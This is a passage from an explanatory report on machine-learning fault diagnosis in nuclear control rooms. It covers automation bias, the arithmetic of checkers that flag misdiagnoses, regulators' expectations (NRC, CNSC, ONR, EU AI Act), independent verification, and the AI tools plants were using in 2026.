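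Stein recommends a similar rule for reviewing safety-significant documents: a qualified reviewer should form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. This is probably the best protection against automation bias, because a person who has not seen the diagnosis cannot be influenced by it. The rule would take time in a control room, but perhaps not much. The Ulsan group's recurrent networks need a minute of data to make a diagnosis, and a crew could use that minute to write down which event it thinks is most likely.

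In their 2023 report, Walker and colleagues also propose an experiment in which plant staff would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The main measure would be participants' ratings of their confidence from 1 to 10. Walker and colleagues argue that higher confidence with the model could reasonably count as better decision-making. This is a mistake, because wrong advice can also increase confidence. They plan to measure accuracy and speed too, but don't say whether any of the model's recommendations would be wrong. The experiment would be a useful test of automation bias if the model gave wrong recommendations in a few scenarios.

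### False flags and "trustworthy" labels

Adding a checker changes how carefully the operator looks at each diagnosis. A flag should make the operator more suspicious, but a label such as Shin and Lee's "trustworthy" may stop the operator from looking at all. Let $c$ be the checker's catch rate, $h_{\text{flag}}$ the share of flagged misdiagnoses that the operator rejects, and $h_{\text{pass}}$ the share of unflagged ones. The operator then rejects this share of all misdiagnoses:

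$$h = c\,h_{\text{flag}} + (1-c)\,h_{\text{pass}}$$

Suppose an operator would reject 60% of misdiagnoses without a checker and 90% of those a checker flags. The results depend on how carefully the operator still examines the diagnoses the checker passes. Only the two catch rates in this table come from real tests.

| Checker | Operator stays as careful ($h_{\text{pass}}$ = 60%) | Half as careful (30%) | Stops looking (0%) |
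|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Lee's classifier, catch rate 88% | 86% | 83% | 79% |
| Consistency check on the GRU model, catch rate 21% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

With the better checker, the operator catches more misdiagnoses than before, even if they no longer question any diagnosis that passes. With the weaker one, the reassuring label causes the operator to miss more misdiagnoses than the flags help them catch, so they would be safer without the checker. A plant should therefore not call a diagnosis "trustworthy" unless the checker has a high catch rate for the kinds of mistake that occur in that plant. Shin and Lee's 88% result, measured on noisy simulator data, doesn't yet justify the label.

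Showing only the flags would help only partly, because people also take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. The display could instead show what the checker tested, for example "explanation typical of this event, sensors not checked". This is less reassuring but shows the operator where to look.

The more direct harm from false flags is that the crew rejects correct diagnoses. With a diagnosis model that is 99% accurate, Shin and Lee's checker would wrongly flag about 312 diagnoses in 10,000. A crew that rejected a third of these would discard 104 correct diagnoses, slightly more than the model's 100 misdiagnoses. The crew also spends time on each flag, possibly while alarms are sounding and a leak is growing.

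People also learn to ignore the warning when false flags are frequent. If the operator were half as careful with diagnoses that pass, Shin and Lee's checker would stop being useful once the operator rejected fewer than about 64% of the flagged misdiagnoses. But abnormal events are so rare that a crew would learn what a flag means mostly in the training simulator, where instructors could mix justified flags, false flags and misdiagnoses that pass the check. According to Stein, exposing aviation trainees to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than only warning them about it.

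The same sessions could provide the missing measurements. A trial would need about 80 misdiagnoses with the label and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share that operators reject. Twenty operators could each judge four in each condition, although more operators would be better because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The misdiagnoses would also have to be rare among the correct diagnoses, because operators who see the model fail in every third scenario will check it much more carefully than those who have watched it succeed for a year.

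## What regulators require before a plant may rely on such a diagnosis

Nuclear regulators ask for more evidence as a system gains influence over the plant. They ask for the least for advice that a crew can ignore, more for advice that the plant's safety depends on, and the most for automatic action. A machine-learning diagnosis is normally advice, although a crew may have little time to check it. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain have so far published plans and principles for AI rather than binding rules. European Union law will impose binding duties on some systems from December 2027.

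### From advice to automatic action

In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes four levels of AI use. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with help that doesn't affect plant safety or control | A tool suggests which pump to inspect next month |
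| 2. Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations that could affect safety | A display names the abnormal event and its procedure |
| 3. Operation | The machine, under human supervision | A program diagnoses a leak and closes a valve while the crew watches |
| 4. Full autonomy | The machine alone | A program deals with the leak without a crew |

The NRC expects that higher levels of autonomy may need greater scrutiny. A diagnosis display in a control room is at level 2, because the operator still decides whether to open the procedure.

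In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC consider the harm an AI failure could do together with the AI's autonomy. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators ask whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. If people can, the plant needs a robust process for doing so. If people can't verify it in a reasonable time, either the AI itself must work properly or more robust systems must limit the harm when it fails.

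A diagnosis display could fall on either side of that line, depending on how much time the crew has. A crew dealing with a small charging line leak may have tens of minutes to compare the diagnosis with the procedure. In a faster event with dozens of alarms, the same crew may only have time to open the procedure the display suggests. A plant might therefore be able to justify the display for slow events but not for fast ones.

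Even advice about maintenance can affect safety indirectly. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often than they should.

A diagnostic display matters much more once a plant's safety case, the written argument and evidence that the plant is safe enough to operate, relies on it. Suppose a crew using only alarms and procedures chooses the wrong procedure in 5% of abnormal events, and a display reduces this to 2%. If the safety case assumes 5%, it remains valid even when the display fails. If it assumes 2%, perhaps to justify a smaller crew, the plant has to show that the figure is right, accounting for what the crew does when the display is wrong. That would take trials in which the display is deliberately made to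 show wrong diagnoses.

### Why a test score is not a failure probability

Engineers state how often conventional safety equipment may fail when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sorts safety functions into four bands. For functions that act only on demand, the least strict band allows a failure probability of 1% to 10%, and the next allows 0.1% to 1%. An advisory display is not one of these safety functions, but the bands show what a numerical claim about its reliability would involve.

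If the diagnosis model's error rate is $e$ and the checker's catch rate is $c$, the share of diagnoses that are wrong and unflagged is

$$u = e(1-c)$$

If a model is wrong 1% of the time and a checker catches 80% of its mistakes, 0.2% of all diagnoses will be wrong and uncaught. On paper, that rate is well within the second band.

The figure depends on the checker catching 80% of the mistakes that actually happen in the plant. Suppose half of those mistakes come from false sensor readings that also make the checker fail, so it catches none of that half and 80% of the rest. The share of wrong, unflagged diagnoses then triples to 0.6%.

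Proving the figure would also be difficult. To be 95% confident that the share is below 0.2%, a plant would need about 1,500 independent abnormal events with no unflagged misdiagnosis. A simulator can produce 1,500 runs, but they would not be independent.

The three regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They think that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance, because complex systems have too many internal states. They advise putting trust in the system around the AI. For example, a plant can use conventional software to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, or add the simplest possible technology to stop an unknown failure from causing harm.

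A program that compares the readings with a procedure's entry conditions would suit this advice well, because engineers can verify it as ordinary software. A classifier trained on explanation patterns suits it less well, because it is another AI component whose failure probability nobody can state, although the regulators do allow AI-based measures as a way to gain some confidence in how an AI system could fail.

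### What three regulators would expect in a control room

The 2024 paper considers an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions, which is similar to a diagnosis display. No standard specifically covers such a system, so the plant can't simply work through a checklist. The regulators would expect it to build its own argument by finding the most suitable standards for control rooms and software safety, identifying the parts that don't work for AI, and proposing measures to manage the remaining risk.

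How strictly a plant should classify an AI tool depends partly on whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. Whether people can verify a diagnosis model's output may depend on the event. Operators can confirm some diagnoses with an instrument the model doesn't use, such as a radiation monitor for a steam generator tube leak.

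Operators can memorise an ordinary logic circuit and notice when it misbehaves, and they can check one instrument against another. But the regulators write that many AI systems give users little information about how the output came from the inputs, and that a transparent interpretation of these systems is not currently feasible. Relevance scores are an attempt to provide one, but two methods can give different scores for the same diagnosis. A plant would therefore have to show that its scores were accurate before basing a safety argument on them.

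The regulators see a risk that operators will second-guess everything the AI recommends, or trust it completely and stop being an effective backup. The regulators suggest that AI systems may need new features to show uncertainty and alarms to signal questionable performance, which is very close to what a checker does. Training may also have to cover how to recognise and respond to an AI failure.

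Verification continues after installation. If a plant replaces a pump, the plant's readings may no longer resemble the data the diagnosis model was trained on. Retraining the model can help, but it can also introduce new errors. A checker like Shin and Lee's would need retraining too, because it learned from the old model's explanations. If several plants install the same model, it could make the same mistake at all of them, which the regulators call a common-cause failure.

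The CNSC, ONR and NRC state in a disclaimer that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the other two.

### The NRC's study of its own rules

In June 2023, the NRC began a study of whether its existing rules could accommodate AI. Researchers at the Southwest Research Institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC published their report in October 2024. The NRC describes the existing framework as generally sufficient but in need of clarification in some areas. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, gave a similar account in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

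The researchers found potential gaps in 71 of the guides, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Some guides were written on the assumption that a person will take an action or carry out a test. Most of the regulations, however, require only that the action be completed, and they generally don't specify a method of calculation. The exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (how well a material resists cracking), which must be based on physics. A plant could therefore propose a diagnosis model under the present regulations, but the guides often lack instructions for evaluating one.

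The institute's recommendations on fail-safe design are the most relevant to diagnosis. Under these recommendations, an AI system should detect inputs that differ greatly from its development data, detect anomalous outputs, and be able to correct errors or stop them from spreading. A check for unseen events would address the recommendation on inputs, and a consistency or explanation check could address the one on outputs.

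The study also describes the usual way to build confidence in a model, which is to check that its error on data withheld from training is similar to its error on the training data. Many published diagnosis models would pass this test easily, because their test runs closely resemble their training runs. The institute asks AI practitioners to recommend further methods, so it evidently does not consider the test sufficient.

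An NRC working group then compared nine options for filling the gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). It preferred guidance, such as a desk guide for staff or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on general AI standards, and changing nothing. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete, and recommends that they meet before the formal application.

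Such guidance would not be legally binding. The NRC's binding requirements are found only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. Its strategic plan, which is also non-binding, lists explainability and verification as research subjects but sets no standard for them. A requirement to check every diagnosis would bind a plant if, for example, the NRC wrote it into the plant's licence.

### The next strategy and the regulator's own use of AI

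The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is due to release a new AI strategy around the end of 2026. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, told a workshop in September that the NRC needs to understand what an AI system does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. Those would be good questions to ask about a diagnosis model. But most of the outcomes she described concern the agency's own efficiency, such as inspectors spending less time on administration.

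The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, also covers the agency's internal use of AI and sets no requirements for plants. According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the agency has replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence" because of a presidential order, so newer documents may use that term.

The NRC plans to use generative AI to help review some licence applications and prepare inspections, so its internal use of AI still matters to a plant's safety case. Stein notes that existing human-factors guidance covers how the regulator evaluates other organisations' automated systems, but not how it conducts its own reviews. If an AI summary omitted a weakness in a plant's argument for a diagnosis model, the reviewer might never look for it.

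Stein recognises that a regulator has protections a control room crew lacks. Reviews last for months, several people examine the same evidence, and staff have to justify their conclusions in writing. But over those months, reviewers can get used to a reliable tool and lose practice in checking documents themselves. A tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

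### Functional safety guidance and the EU AI Act

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, applies this concept to AI. Engineers first classify how they use the AI, for instance whether it can make automatic decisions within a safety function or only supports diagnostics. They then ask whether existing safety standards can fully cover the technology. If not, they identify the properties the system needs, such as robustness and a suitable degree of explainability, and look for methods to demonstrate them.

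The document also discusses using a simpler, non-AI component to supervise the AI, much as the three nuclear regulators suggest. The document is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is more cautious and does not recommend using AI to correct faults in the three strictest of its four bands.

The EU AI Act, which is binding, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in certain other infrastructure. From December 2027, providers of such systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must also give users enough information to interpret the output. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or override it, and should be aware of automation bias.

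Whether these duties apply to a diagnosis display depends on its role. The Act defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A display that only saves an operator some reading might not meet this definition, but one used to support a power station's safety case probably would. A chemical works that supplies none of the listed services would not fall under this heading, although the Act has separate rules for AI in certain regulated products.

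Under the Act, providers assess their own compliance for infrastructure of this kind, without an outside body. A nuclear plant would still have to satisfy its national nuclear regulator.

### What independent verification means

Safety engineers use the term independent verification for work by people outside the development team, much of it before a system enters service. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software that the three nuclear regulators list among the relevant ones, describes independence in three respects:

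- **Technical judgement:** The verifiers did not help to build the system. They work out for themselves what it has to do and choose their own tests and tools.
- **Management:** A separate organisation decides what to examine and can report a problem without the developers' permission.
- **Budget:** The developers do not control the verifiers' money, so they can't stop an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

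A second model built by the same team, such as the Ulsan group's explanation check, lacks this independence even if it uses a different algorithm.

Suppose a team believes that sensor noise causes most misdiagnoses, so it adds noise to the simulator data and builds a checker that catches the resulting mistakes. An outside verifier might test what happens when a transmitter sticks at its last value, and discover that the model and the checker both fail. Working alone, the team may never run that test. If it runs the test a week before delivery, the people who would have to fix the problem also decide whether the result matters.

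A separate organisation can still check a diagnosis poorly. If it ran the developers' test data through the developers' model, it would only confirm the published accuracy. It could learn much more by testing the model on faults the developers had not chosen, data from a different simulator, recordings from the plant, or false sensor readings.

Outside verifiers examine the system at intervals, while a checker examines each diagnosis as the model produces it. A plant that relied on diagnoses would have good reason to use both, and to have the verifiers measure the model's accuracy, how often the checker catches wrong diagnoses, and how often it flags correct ones.

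### Mock safety cases and real ones

Regulators have practised some of these decisions on hypothetical cases. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs a project called RegLab in which regulators, plant operators and technology experts examine a new technology together. Its first full cycle covered identifying and resolving plant issues and events, with AI as one of the tools (OECD NEA, 2025).

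Participants in the International RegLab Project worked through a mock safety case for a system that detects anomalies in live plant data. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists better safety margins among the benefits they saw. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they also found that such a system is still hard to justify technically, and that explainability alone is not enough when the safety consequences are high.

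Their suggestions for high-stakes decisions included checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. They also wanted tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. For a diagnosis model, this would mean that a convincing explanation pattern could be part of the evidence in a safety case but would not be sufficient on its own.

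World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* describes a similar exercise, in which Britain's nuclear regulators used mock safety cases for two other applications, maintenance planning and robots in confined spaces. In *Regulatory sandboxing*, the ONR explains that an independent regulatory team will assess any real proposal. The officials who helped explore an idea therefore don't decide whether a plant may use it, and a company can't treat a successful exercise as approval.

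None of these regulators' papers, workshop accounts or industry announcements describes a regulator accepting a machine-learning diagnosis as part of a real safety case, though a regulator may have done so. Dennis cites the NRC's earlier evaluations of machine learning as a guide to reviewing modern systems. In its plan for 2023 to 2027, the NRC expected that within a few years a plant or an applicant would use AI in a way that needed the agency's approval.

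### What plants were using in 2026

The most widely available tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), works with documents. Atomic Canyon launched it in August 2026 for commercial plants that are members of the industry organisations behind the tool. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that one assistant answers questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, while another searches the industry's records of past events. Neither function involves operating plant equipment. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that tested the assistants for six months.

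Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. That would bring the company's work closer to fault diagnosis, though an engineer looking up similar failures has more time than a crew during an abnormal event.

Nuclearn sells a product called Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. Nuclearn (2026) claims that several nuclear plants already use it and now respond to alarms and diagnose problems significantly faster. The announcement does not name the plants or report the product's accuracy, catch rate or false-flag rate, so it is evidence that plants use the product but not that they can rely on its diagnoses.

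Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* reported in about 2024 that AI systems would still have a human overseer for the foreseeable future and would not perform safety-related functions. An advisory tool is consistent with these limits, and a plant can install one without making its safety case depend on it.

### The critics and the industry's reply

Some critics object to how fast nuclear regulation as a whole is changing. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) examines initiatives to speed up nuclear projects, often to supply electricity for AI, including policies that would relax regulatory practices. It questions whether these initiatives justify the risks to safety and security. Its argument is not about fault diagnosis, but shorter reviews could leave less time to verify a diagnosis model independently.

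Once an AI system suggests an answer, people tend to consider fewer alternatives. Stein argues that the central question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, not only how often it makes them. Requiring a human to approve each diagnosis does not ensure that errors are caught, because the human may approve almost everything.

The industry replies that people stay in charge and can check the tools. Trey Lauderdale, the founder of Atomic Canyon, told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that every answer from NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, includes citations that plant staff can check. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute labelled every screenshot of the pilot version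 as unverified output.

Citations are a good safeguard for a document search if people open them. An engineer who doubts an answer about a pump's maintenance limit can read the cited page, but a diagnosis based on hundreds of changing readings has no such page. The nearest equivalent is the procedure's list of entry conditions, which an operator can confirm only if the instruments are right and there is time to look.
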